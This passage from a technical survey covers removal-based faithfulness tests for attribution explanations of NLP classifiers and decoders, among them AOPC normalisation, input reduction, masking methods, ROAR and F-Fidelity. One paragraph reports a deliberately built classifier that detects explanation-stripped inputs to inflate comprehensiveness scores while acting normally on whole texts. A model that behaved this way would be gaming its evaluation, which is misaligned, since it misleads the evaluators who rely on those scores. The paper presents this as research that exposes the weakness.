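DeYoung and colleagues set *k* to the average number of words that people marked as evidence in each dataset. This takes little computation and treats all explainers alike, but a model may use far fewer or far more words than a person would mark. Percentages are a problem for short texts. The shortest texts in the benchmark average 16 tokens, so 1% and 5% both come to less than one token. If the software rounds down, three of the six terms in the average are zero for every explainer.

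Long texts can make the average less informative in another way. If three words in a 200-word review decide the label, confidence reaches its lowest point once all three are removed, and nearly all the remaining steps add the same drop to the average. An explanation that leads to their removal within 3 steps then scores almost the same as one that takes 10. Plotting the drop in confidence against the number of words removed would show the difference.

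### Why raw scores cannot be compared between models

Removing words can lower a model's confidence in its label by at most 0.6 if it starts at 60%, but by up to 0.99 if it starts at 99%. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores also depend on how many words a model uses. Edin and colleagues show this with two toy models, each of which adds up the weights of whichever of four inputs are present. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second, so both output 1 when all the inputs are present. Each model's weights explain it perfectly, yet the first gets a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and the second 0.90. On sufficiency, where lower is better, they get 0.50 and 0.35. The second model scores better on both measures only because it relies mostly on one input.

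The best possible score also depends on how the model combines words. No explanation of the two-adjective classifier can score above 0.30. If the classifier instead needed both adjectives to output 0.9, removing either one alone would lower the output, and the best possible score would be 0.40.

Edin and colleagues found similar differences in real models. On business reviews of up to 12 words, the highest achievable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on business reviews. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but far below it for the BERT model.

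Normalized AOPC rescales each score by the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the words could achieve on that model and text:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

The limits for the two-adjective classifier are 0.10 and 0.30, so the Shapley explanation scores 1 and the tied leave-one-out explanation scores 0.5. Both toy models with weights score 1.

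Finding the limits takes the most computation. Edin and colleagues' exact method tries every order of removing the words, and 12 words have 479 million orders. A faster exact method should be possible, because the model's output depends on which words are missing, not the order they were removed in, and 12 words have only 4,096 subsets. For longer texts they use beam search, which builds the orders word by word and keeps only the best few at each step. Keeping five was enough on most datasets, and a 100-word text then took about a minute with BERT on a data-centre graphics chip. Models of news topics needed 1,000, or about 1.4 million model calls for a typical 37-word item.

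Normalising AOPC scores often changed which models ranked as better explained. Kendall's correlation between the raw and normalised comprehensiveness rankings of models was 0.25 on news topics but 0.93 on film reviews. The ranking of explainers within a model changed much less, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.99, so a raw AOPC is usually good enough for choosing an explainer for one model. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that used raw scores to compare models, and those comparisons need recalculating.

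A normalised score of 1 doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. The upper limit comes from the most damaging order the search can find, and the damage may come from odd reactions to incomplete sentences that are unrelated to how the model processes the whole text. The score is also unstable when the two limits are close together, because the formula divides by a number near zero.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far a model's reaction to missing words can raise its raw comprehensiveness score. They placed a detector in front of a film-review classifier to recognise whether a text was whole, contained only the explanation's words or had lost them. Whole texts went to the original classifier. For texts without the explanation's words, the detector set the confidence in the original label to zero. The comprehensiveness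 of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while accuracy and explanations on whole texts stayed the same. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65. This system was built deliberately, but a developer who selects or trains models for high comprehensiveness could move towards the same behaviour without noticing.

### Input reduction

An early warning about removal came from taking out the words that seemed not to matter. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, called their procedure input reduction. It works as follows:

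1. Score every word by a gradient approximation to leave-one-out.
2. Remove the word with the lowest score.
3. If the prediction is still the same, score the remaining words again and repeat.
4. Stop just before the prediction would change.

They also used a beam search to find the shortest text that kept the prediction.

One of their models answered questions about a passage. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it correctly chose "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. Across the dataset, the reduced questions averaged 2.3 words. People scored 32 out of 100 on the reduced questions, down from 81 on the full ones. Given a choice between a reduced question and one of the same length made by removing words at random, they preferred the reduced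 one only 54% of the time. Feng and colleagues got similar results for answering questions about images and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Only the question was shortened, so the model still had the whole passage. A passage about what Tesla did with some money may contain just one likely answer, and a model can learn to find such answers without relying much on the question. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, found the same tendency in a BERT model that answers multiple-choice exam questions. When they replaced the questions with empty text, the model kept its original answer 64% of the time. However, Feng and colleagues report similar reductions for film reviews, where the model has no second text to use.

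These results show that a model's confidence is a poor measure of how much evidence it has. Training had rewarded the models for confident answers on complete inputs but had not taught them to be unsure about fragments. Feng and colleagues tested this explanation by training the models further to be uncertain on reduced texts. Accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall, the average reduced question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and people's score on the reduced questions rose from 32 to 52. Further training on randomly shortened texts did not have this effect. Since the reduction procedure had not changed, the models must have caused much of the nonsense in the original reduced texts.

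The results are weaker evidence against explainers. In another example, a passage names the places where two American football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Input reduction removed "Broncos" first. Without that word, a person can't tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence hardly changed. An explanation that gives "Broncos" a low score therefore describes the model correctly, even though it looks wrong. Feng and colleagues make the same point, and add that leave-one-out would miss a similar fault that appears only after several other words have been removed.

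Leave-one-out scores can also change abruptly during the reduction. In one question, "advertisement" had the highest score at the second step and the lowest at the third, after only one other word was removed. An explanation of the full text therefore does not reliably show which words matter once some are missing, yet a removal test uses the original ranking at every step.

Input reduction also exposes a problem with sufficiency. As an explanation of the answer about Tesla, the word "did" has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91, or −0.13, which is better than the zero that an explanation containing every word of the question would get. The score correctly shows that the model needed no other word from the question, but it doesn't show that "did" led the model to its answer when it was given the whole question.

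### When a large fall is a weakness

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, examined a version of the test that replaces the highest-ranked token with an unknown-word token, then the next, until the label changes. The fidelity of a model over *K* texts is

$$\mathrm{Fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{C_i}{N_i}$$

where *N*ᵢ is the number of tokens in text *i* and *C*ᵢ is the number masked when the label changes. A text whose label never changes contributes the worst possible value, whatever the quality of its explanation.

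One example is the passage "The beautiful images and solemn words", from a positive film review. Integrated Gradients ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest, as a reader might. Masking all three lowered the probability of a positive label from 99% to 72%, but masking "The" as well raised it to 86%, and then masking "and" raised it to 95%. The explanation correctly identified the most important words, but the masking test did not reflect this because the model tended to predict "positive" when few words were left.

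Crothers and colleagues ran the test on BERT and RoBERTa with four datasets, using about 200 texts for each combination. The last column below is calculated from their figures and covers only the texts whose label changed.

| Texts | Model | Fidelity | Label never changed | Tokens masked before a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | BERT | 49.1 | 35.0% | 24% |
| Film-review sentences | RoBERTa | 45.5 | 35.5% | 29% |
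| Wikipedia comments | BERT | 30.4 | 9.0% | 67% |
| Wikipedia comments | RoBERTa | 11.8 | 86.0% | 16% |
| Other online comments | BERT | 10.3 | 88.0% | 14% |
| Other online comments | RoBERTa | 5.0 | 94.0% | 17% |
| Climate tweets | BERT | 67.8 | 5.5% | 28% |
| Climate tweets | RoBERTa | 72.2 | 14.0% | 16% |

The Wikipedia models classify comments as toxic or harmless about equally well. BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's, but that doesn't necessarily make BERT easier to explain, because about 91% of the comments in this dataset are harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment will hardly ever make it abusive. A model should therefore keep its label on most texts, as RoBERTa did. BERT changed its label on 91% of them, typically after two-thirds of the tokens were masked. When RoBERTa changed its label, it did so after only 16% of the tokens were masked. That would fit a model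 that stops calling a comment toxic once the insult is gone and otherwise leaves harmless comments alone, though the 16% figure is based on only about 28 texts. Splitting the results by label would show whether RoBERTa behaves this way.

Crothers and colleagues attribute the differences partly to masked texts being out-of-distribution inputs. In film-review sentences, masking just two tokens moved the models' internal vectors well away from those for ordinary text. On the Wikipedia comments, masking changed RoBERTa's vectors less than BERT's, which may be why RoBERTa's labels stayed the same.

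Masking the top words also resembles an attack on the classifier. An attacker looks for the smallest edit that changes the label without changing what the text is about. In one news item, "venezuela prepares for chavez recall vote", an attack changed "vote" to "election" and BERT's label went from world news to business news. Masking "vote" had the same effect. In a removal test, this change counts as a success for the explanation, but a security tester would count it as a fault in the model. Both can be right, because the explanation may correctly identify a word the model depends on too much.

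Crothers and colleagues trained 32 models to resist four kinds of attack and found no regular effect on fidelity, although earlier work had suggested that such training raises it. On film-review sentences, fidelity for ordinary texts hardly changed. For RoBERTa on the second set of online comments, it rose from 5.0 to between 60 and 87. If fidelity measured how easily a model can be explained, the same kind of training would have made one model vastly easier to explain and left another almost unchanged, which is hard to believe. Crothers and colleagues propose calling the quantity "sensitivity to iterative masking" and advise against using it to compare models. They still accept it for comparing explanations of a single model, where the reaction to masking is at least the same for every explainer.

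A small fall is just as hard to interpret. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied a BERT-based model that detects dementia from transcripts of speech with 83% accuracy. Masking the tokens that Integrated Gradients ranked highest had little effect on the predicted probability of dementia, or raised it. They conclude that the explanations are not faithful at the level of single tokens. However, many of the top tokens came from the speaking task or transcription conventions. If these cues are spread through a transcript, masking a few may leave enough for the model to make the same prediction. The model also makes its diagnosis by filling in a mask token at the end of a prompt, so adding more mask tokens may disturb the prediction for reasons unrelated to the words they replace.

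### Dense and sparse explanations of decoder models

Some newer tests use the scores, not just the ranking. In Soft-NS, a version of sufficiency, the tester keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and replaces the embeddings of the other words with zeros. A word scoring 0.9 is therefore kept nine times out of ten on average. Soft-NC, the counterpart of comprehensiveness, removes each word with that probability instead. Both tests measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change, relative to the change when every embedding is zero.

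The amount of text that Soft-NS keeps depends on the explainer. If *s*ᵢ is the score of word *i*, Soft-NS keeps Σ*s*ᵢ words on average, so a dense explanation, which gives many words a substantial score, leaves more of the text than a sparse one. Keeping more text usually changes the output less, so the dense explanation tends to get a better sufficiency score even if it ranks the words badly. It also has an advantage on Soft-NC, because high scores there cause more text to be removed.

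Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared how many words different explainers kept on film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Several gradient-based explainers kept about 20 words on average, compared with 62 for the paper's own explainer, Grad-ELLM, and 80 for random scores. Random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, just behind Grad-ELLM's 0.138, while every other explainer got 0.09 or less.

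Their correction is to raise every score to a power α, chosen separately for each explanation so that the average equals a target π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here *m* is the number of words. A four-word text with scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 keeps 1.8 words on average. With α = 2, the scores become 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.09, and the average falls to 1.08 words, but the ranking of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve. The correction can't help where an explainer gives many words a score of exactly zero, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

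With this control, no explainer was clearly best on sufficiency. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, but the evidence for its lead is weak. On one model it led by 0.003. On the other, its lead came from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where it scored 2.40. It scored below 0.8 on each of the other four datasets, and its average over those four was lower than the averages for attention weights, DeepLIFT and Value Zeroing, an explainer that zeroes one word's internal vectors at a time.

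Most explainers beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5, meaning the test kept or removed more than half the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context to do the task at all or whether the explainers rank the wrong words highest. Either way, these results give little evidence that the few words an explainer ranks highest for a large decoder are the ones that matter most.

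### Judging leave-one-out by leaving words out

Comprehensiveness with *k* = 1 deletes the top word and measures the fall in confidence. Ju and colleagues point out that leave-one-out makes the same calculation for every word, so no other explainer can do better on this measure. Zhou and Shah state this as a theorem for two scores: how often removing the top word changes the label, and how well the explanation's scores match the falls from deleting each word alone. On the second score, leave-one-out gets a correlation of 1.0 by construction, while LIME, the next best of the established explainers, got 0.53 for a RoBERTa model on film-review sentences.

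Ju and colleagues go further, arguing that every removal test merely measures how closely one explainer resembles another. They compared leave-one-out, Marg and HEDGE on a BERT film-review classifier. Leave-one-out did best when the test deleted words, scoring 0.541 to Marg's 0.477. Marg, which scores a word by substituting likely alternatives, did best when the test substituted words this way, scoring 0.391 to leave-one-out's 0.378. HEDGE, which scores a word by replacing the rest of the sentence with padding tokens, came last in both tests but did best when the test replaced low-ranked words with padding tokens.

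Leave-one-out's advantage is smaller when a test removes many words. Zhou and Shah found that it scored 0.509 on comprehensiveness averaged over every *k*, behind LIME at 0.682, SHAP at 0.612 and Integrated Gradients at 0.525. LIME and SHAP delete words in groups, so unlike leave-one-out, they can detect when two words are redundant with each other. These scores are some evidence that the averaged test measures more than resemblance to leave-one-out, though the test may favour LIME and SHAP because it also deletes words in groups.

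Zhou and Shah base an explainer on this circularity. If high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency make an explanation good, an explainer can search directly for the ranking of words that achieves them. Their beam search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740. Its fastest version reached 0.717 in 0.4 seconds per sentence, while LIME took 4.8 seconds to reach 0.682. They recommend using the search as an explainer and found little sign that it had overfitted to the two scores it optimised.

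They also ran a test in which no explainer has a built-in advantage. They randomised the labels of film reviews, edited the texts so that only certain words predicted the new labels, and trained models on the result, so they knew which words an explanation should find. When the clue was one inserted word, leave-one-out, LIME and the beam search all found it every time. When the clue was a whole inserted sentence and every text contained one, the beam search ranked 67% of the sentence's words at the top, compared with 72% for both LIME and leave-one-out. When the clues were small words such as "a" and "the" throughout the text, SHAP did best at 65%, followed by the beam search at 60%, while leave-one-out reached only 40%. So the beam search, which had the best removal scores, was not the best at finding the words known to predict the labels.

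## How the way a word is removed changes the verdict

A tester who removes a word has to decide what to put in its place. The table shows the results of six methods for removing both adjectives from "a gorgeous, high-spirited musical". The replacement words are invented, and the comma is left out.

| Removal method | What the model receives | Length | Grammar | Evidence left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
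| Deletion | "a musical" | shorter | intact here, often broken | the shorter length |
| Mask token | "a", two mask tokens, "musical" | same | gaps | the number of missing words |
| Unknown-word token | "a", two unknown-word tokens, "musical" | same | gaps | the number of missing words |
| Zero embedding | "a", two rows of zeros, "musical" | same | gaps | the number of missing words |
| Language-model infill | "a charming romantic musical" | same | intact | new words, which may also be praise |
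| Filler from other texts | "a the station musical" | same | broken | stray clues from the other texts |

Deletion works with any model, but it shortens the text. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, use mask tokens instead because a text's length can be a clue to its label. Mask tokens suit encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which learned to fill them in during pre-training. However, pre-training masked only 12% to 15% of the tokens, while a removal test may mask nearly all of them. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, add that a model probably forgets how to handle masks while it learns to classify.

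Most decoders have no mask token because they are trained to predict the next token. Unknown-word tokens are a poor substitute in any model whose training data rarely included them. Zero embeddings require access to the model's internals, and neither encoders nor decoders are normally trained on them. Infill and filler use only ordinary tokens, so they suit both kinds of model, although infill needs a language model to generate the words.

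Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing a word: deletion, mask tokens, zero embeddings, infill, and leaving the word in place but blocking the rest of the network from attending to it. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two datasets, then removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens by each method and measured accuracy. Mask tokens and blocked attention lowered accuracy the least. With BERT on film reviews, zero embeddings lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than mask tokens did. With RoBERTa, deletion lowered it by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did.

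Infill, the only method designed to produce fluent text, was often more than 10 points behind the best method. Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a measure of how unfamiliar the edited texts are to the model, which would make infilled texts among the least familiar. A simpler explanation is that infill adds new evidence. If the language model fills the gaps in a positive review with "dull" and "overlong", a classifier that changes its label to negative is correct about the new text.

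### The out-of-distribution objection

An edited text is usually an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything the model saw in training. A fall in confidence may therefore come from the odd input and not from the lost evidence. The two effects add up to the fall that the tester measures:

$$f(x) - f(\tilde x) = \bigl[f(x) - q\bigr] + \bigl[q - f(\tilde x)\bigr]$$

Here *x̃* is the edited text and *q* is the confidence that the remaining words justify, which a model trained on such texts would give. Suppose the tested model's confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.55 after the edit, and *q* is 0.80. Lost evidence then accounts for 0.15 of the fall and the unfamiliar input for 0.25, but the tester can measure only the total of 0.40.

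Hase and colleagues accept that the problem is real but find this version of the objection too weak. They argue that there is no doubt about what caused the fall in a given trained model, because the tester replaced some words and the output changed. If the edited text had been in the training data, "we would be talking about a different model".

Their own argument is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on chance details of training. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then explains each label by masking the word. Every score compares the output for a word with the output for a lone mask token, which never appeared in the training data. The output for the mask therefore depends largely on things like the random seed. One training run might give the mask a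 0.5 probability of being positive, and another 0.9. If both runs give "gorgeous" 0.95, its score is 0.45 in one and 0.05 in the other, even if the two models agree on every real word.

### One missing word or half the text

How much the removal method matters depends on how much text is missing. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured how far a BERT classifier's accuracy fell on the edited texts that leave-one-out and LIME use. LIME's edited texts lose half their words on average. The table gives the fall in percentage points.

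| Edit | Review sentences | Sentence pairs | Questions about passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One word replaced by BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| LIME's deletions | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Deleting one word does little harm to the classifier's accuracy, and replacing it with a word that reads naturally is hardly any better. Accuracy falls further under LIME, but this doesn't prove that broken text caused the extra errors, because a person who saw only half the words would make more mistakes too.

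Pham and colleagues tested a claim that infill improves leave-one-out. The infill explainer they tested masks a word, uses BERT to predict likely replacements, and compares the original output with the average output over those replacements, weighted by their probabilities. The original claim relied on a removal test that also used BERT to replace words. The infill explainer beat leave-one-out on that test but did worse than leave-one-out when the test deleted words, the same bias that Ju and colleagues found.

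Infill also fails when the missing word is easy to guess. In "prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the explainer removes the word and then puts it back. Suppose BERT gives the original word a probability of 0.98, and the classifier's confidence is 0.9 with that word and 0.1 with any other. The average confidence after infilling is 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.884, a fall of only 0.016, even though the classifier depends completely on the word. When Pham and colleagues gave the classifier's last layer random weights, the score for "hot" stayed close to zero. The problem is common, since BERT's first guess was the original word in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the dataset.

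A score near zero can still be correct if the user wants to know how much information a word adds to the rest of the text. "Hot" adds almost nothing to "air balloons", which already implies it. But the score doesn't show whether the classifier used the word.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to decoders without a second model. For a prompt *p* and the model's response *r*, the score of token *i* is

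$$A_i = \log\frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_w P(r \mid p_{i\to w})\;P(w \mid p_{-i})}$$

where *w* runs over the whole vocabulary, *p*ᵢ→w is the prompt with *w* in position *i*, and *p*₋ᵢ is the prompt with that position left open. A decoder predicts only forwards, so they use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each *w* is given the tokens on both sides. The method needs no mask token and does not shorten the prompt. It is expensive, though. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt takes about a million model runs, and their experiments cover seven prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

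The substitutes are not always real words. One Llama model split "Passage" into two tokens and gave "entence" a higher probability than "age" as the second token, which turns the word into "Passentence".

### ICE and random word sets

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how often the removal method changes the verdict on an explanation. Their test is a form of sufficiency that normally keeps the top 20% of words. They call the share of the prediction that survives the normalized score retention:

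$$\mathrm{NSR}_o(r) = \frac{s(x_o^r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Here *s*(*x*) is the model's score for its prediction on the whole text, and *s*(∅) is its score for that prediction on an empty text. The term *s*(*x*ₒʳ) is the score when the tester keeps the words *r* and removes the others by method *o*. A value of 1 means the kept words preserve the full score, and 0 means they score no higher than an empty text.

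In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model labels "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" positive with a score of 0.78 and scores an empty text 0.50. An explanation based on attention weights picks "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words lowers the score to 0.72, so the retention, or the share of the original margin over the empty text that remains, is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. Replacing those words with filler tokens from other texts in the dataset gives a score of 0.61 and a retention of 0.39. They call this replacement method retrieval infill, and they filter out filler words that would give away the label.

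Two randomly chosen words might have preserved just as much of the prediction. The test therefore draws 50 random word sets of the same size, *r*₁ to *r*₅₀, and counts how many the explanation beats:

$$\mathrm{WR} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\mathrm{NSR}(r) > \mathrm{NSR}(r_i)\bigr]$$

Random words are the baseline, so a useless explanation should have a win rate of about 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60%, weakly faithful from 55% to 60%, near-random from 50% to 55%, and anti-faithful below 50%. In the example, the win rate is 92% with deletion and 68% with filler. They describe the 68% result as "weakly faithful", although it is above their 60% threshold for faithful.

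Very short texts limit the win rate. A five-word text has only ten word pairs, and one of these is the explanation's own pair, which can't beat itself. Even a perfect explanation would therefore average no more than 90% on such texts.

The experiments used seven decoders with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and 500 texts from each of four English datasets. The table shows the win rates of attention explanations on two of these datasets. In e-SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

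| Model | e-SNLI, deletion | e-SNLI, filler | Long reviews, deletion | Long reviews, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.0% | 68.2% | 44.0% | 38.3% |
| LFM2 | 66.6% | 65.5% | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 86.4% | 42.6% | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.2% | 74.0% | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.3% | 77.5% | 94.9% | 96.3% |
| Mistral | 71.1% | 67.5% | 83.8% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek | 63.7% | 65.5% | 84.6% | 80.5% |

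For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, replacing words with filler instead of deleting them lowered the win rate of attention explanations from 86.4% to 42.6%, from clearly better than random words to worse. Gradient explanations of the same model had win rates of 83.7% with deletion and 83.4% with filler. Attention was therefore slightly better than gradients with deletion and far worse with filler.

A gap this large is unusual. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, the median difference between the two methods was about 3 points. Switching methods moved the win rate across the 55% line in 5 of the 28. On the three datasets of short texts, deletion gave the higher win rate in two-thirds of cases. On long reviews, filler gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves badly damaged text, while filler at least preserves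 its length.

With deletion, the explanations had a win rate below 50% against random words in 18 of 56 settings, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In four review sentences that Basu and Chakraborty examined, the gradient explanation picked a word such as "a" or "uses" over adjectives like "gorgeous". However, half of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, too close to chance to show that the explanation was worse than random.

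The formula itself may also cause some low win rates. If the model scores the whole text lower than an empty one, the denominator is negative and the ranking of word sets reverses. Unless the software handles this case, an explanation then scores worse for preserving the prediction. Ties also count against the explanation. When removed words were replaced with unknown-word tokens, GPT-2's attention explanations had a win rate of 12.9% on 100 review sentences, compared with 59.8% when the words were deleted. If the masked texts produced random outputs, the win rate should be near 50%. Many identical outputs would create ties, which would explain a much lower figure.

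The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the removal method. For GPT-2 on review sentences, the attention win rate was 72.7% with one prompt and 43.4% with a shorter one. GPT-2 was also bad at some of these tasks. Its accuracy on e-SNLI was 31% to 34%, about what guessing among three labels would give, so there may have been little reasoning for an explanation to capture.

Random baselines are useful even with a single removal method. Basu and Chakraborty also compared raw comprehensiveness with win rates in 120 settings where they removed steps from a model's written reasoning. The two measures disagreed in 53 settings, and in 49 of those only the raw score was favourable. Removing any steps lowered the score so much that random steps looked important too. The exact counts depend on their cut-offs, 0.5 for the raw score and 55% for the win rate.

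A stricter baseline would use the best of many random sets. Hase and colleagues gave each explainer about 1,000 model runs per text and used a random search that kept the best-scoring word set. The search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, so an explanation that beats most random sets isn't necessarily close to the best available.

### Retraining without the removed words

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed one remedy for unfamiliar inputs, in work on images. Their method, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), removes the 10% of each training and test example that the explanation ranks highest, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy, then repeats this with 20%, 30% and so on. Because each new model is trained on examples with parts removed, such examples are no longer unfamiliar inputs when it is tested. If the explanation is faithful, accuracy should fall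 further than when random parts are removed.

Pham and colleagues ran this test on review sentences. Removing the 10% of words that leave-one-out ranked highest lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 74.6%, while removing random words lowered it only to 89.2%. The infill version of leave-one-out did slightly worse than the plain version, lowering accuracy to 76.2%, and at 20% and 30% removal the two versions were statistically indistinguishable. LIME, however, improved slightly but consistently when BERT filled the gaps in its copies. This fits the accuracy figures above, since LIME's copies have far more missing words to repair.

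ROAR can't always distinguish a wrong explanation from redundant text. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", an explanation might correctly identify "great" as a word the model used. The tester masks "great" and retrains, but the new model learns to use "liked" and stays accurate. Madsen and colleagues (2021) solve this by computing a new explanation after each round of masking and retraining. "Liked" should then move to the top of the ranking and be masked in the next round. On artificial data with 16 inputs, four of which carried the same information, this recursive version matched the ideal removal order, while plain ROAR did not.

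Each score is the area between the accuracy curves for random words and for the explanation's words, as a share of the largest area possible. With RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients scored 57% on judging sentence pairs but −28% on one set of artificial reasoning puzzles, where plain gradients scored 34%. With a recurrent network on the sentence pairs, Integrated Gradients scored −14% and attention scored 37%. A tester therefore can't choose one explainer for every model and task, and the extra computation in Integrated Gradients does not guarantee a better explanation.

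Retraining takes a lot of computation. Nine levels of masking and five random seeds require 45 trained models for each explainer and dataset, and the recursive version also needs new explanations for the whole dataset at every level. Retraining can also leak the labels. Explanations of the correct label mark "bad" in negative reviews but not in positive ones, so the tester masks it only in the negative reviews. A review that still contains "bad" is then probably positive, and the new model can learn this. Madsen and colleagues argue that the leak can only make an explanation look less faithful than it is. They acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that the test measures how well an explainer works for a type of model trained on a task and can't evaluate explanations of one particular trained model.

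### Training the model to accept masks

A developer can instead teach a model to handle missing words before deploying it. Madsen and colleagues (2023) do this while fine-tuning RoBERTa to classify texts. They leave half of each training batch unmasked, and in each text of the other half they mask a randomly chosen share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%. The tester can then run the removal test on the same model that makes the predictions, without training another.

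They also check whether the masked texts are in-distribution for the model. They record the model's internal values on randomly masked validation texts, then use a statistical test to compare these with the values on texts masked according to an explanation. Finding no difference is reassuring but doesn't prove that the texts are in-distribution. In experiments on 16 datasets, explainers that mask words were generally more faithful than those that use gradients.

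Hase and colleagues had tried similar training with texts that kept only 5% to 50% of their words. Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with words removed rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between removal methods almost disappeared. The best comprehensiveness score found by random search also fell, by 24 points on one dataset of yes-or-no questions. Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that scores are inflated for models without this training, because it is easy to find fragments that push their confidence towards 0 or 1.

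The scores may also be lower because a model trained on texts with missing words learns to use several clues where an ordinary model uses one. Removing a word would then lower its confidence less because it depends less on that word. The scores alone can't distinguish this effect from the removal of a distortion.

Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, generates text by filling in masked tokens, so it has seen masks since its first stage of training. It scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Its developers argue that removal tests on ordinary models measure how those models extrapolate to unfamiliar inputs. But a model that has learned to fill gaps may also guess the missing word. As with infill, removing a predictable word, such as "hot" before "air balloons",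 might then hardly change the output.

### F-Fidelity

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, leave the original model alone and fine-tune a copy of it on texts with random words masked. No explanation guides the masking, so this avoids ROAR's label leak, and one copy can test every explainer. The test then removes a random selection of the words that the explanation marked and averages the results over several selections. The number removed each time is

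$$m = \min(\alpha s,\; \beta n)$$

where *s* is the number of marked words, α is the share of them that the tester wants to remove, *n* is the length of the text and β is the largest share masked during fine-tuning. With 60 marked words in a 200-word review, α = 0.5 would remove 30 words, but β = 0.1 limits the number to 20. The copy therefore never faces a text with more words missing than it met in fine-tuning.

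Zheng and colleagues checked the test by adding noise to one explanation in five steps. A good test should rank the original and the five noisier versions from least to most noisy. On one set of photographs, with the GradCAM explainer, simply removing the top-ranked pixels put the versions largely in reverse order, with a rank correlation of −0.81. ROAR did worse, at −0.99, while F-Fidelity reached 0.60.

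On text, however, plain removal ranked the versions almost perfectly for both film reviews and yes-or-no questions. Zheng and colleagues conclude that text models handle missing tokens well. They suggest first measuring a model's accuracy at several levels of random masking and, if it drops little, using the simpler test without fine-tuning.

This weakens the out-of-distribution objection for text, but only for an easy comparison. All six versions come from the same explainer, and the noise rises in steps of 20 percentage points, so a removal test could rank them correctly even if odd inputs doubled every score. Choosing between two real explainers is harder because they may pick different kinds of words and leave different kinds of fragments. The reversal between attention and gradients on Llama 3.2 is an example, and ranking noisy copies of one explanation would not have revealed it.

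### Whether an adapted model is still the right one to test

Each remedy has a different main drawback.

| Remedy | Model tested | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR, plain or recursive | new models for each explainer | dozens of trainings per explainer | leaks labels |
| Mask training | the deployed model | one altered training run | must happen before deployment |
| F-Fidelity | a fine-tuned copy | one fine-tuning per model and dataset | the copy may behave differently |
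| ICE | the original model | 50 random sets per text and method | the methods may disagree |

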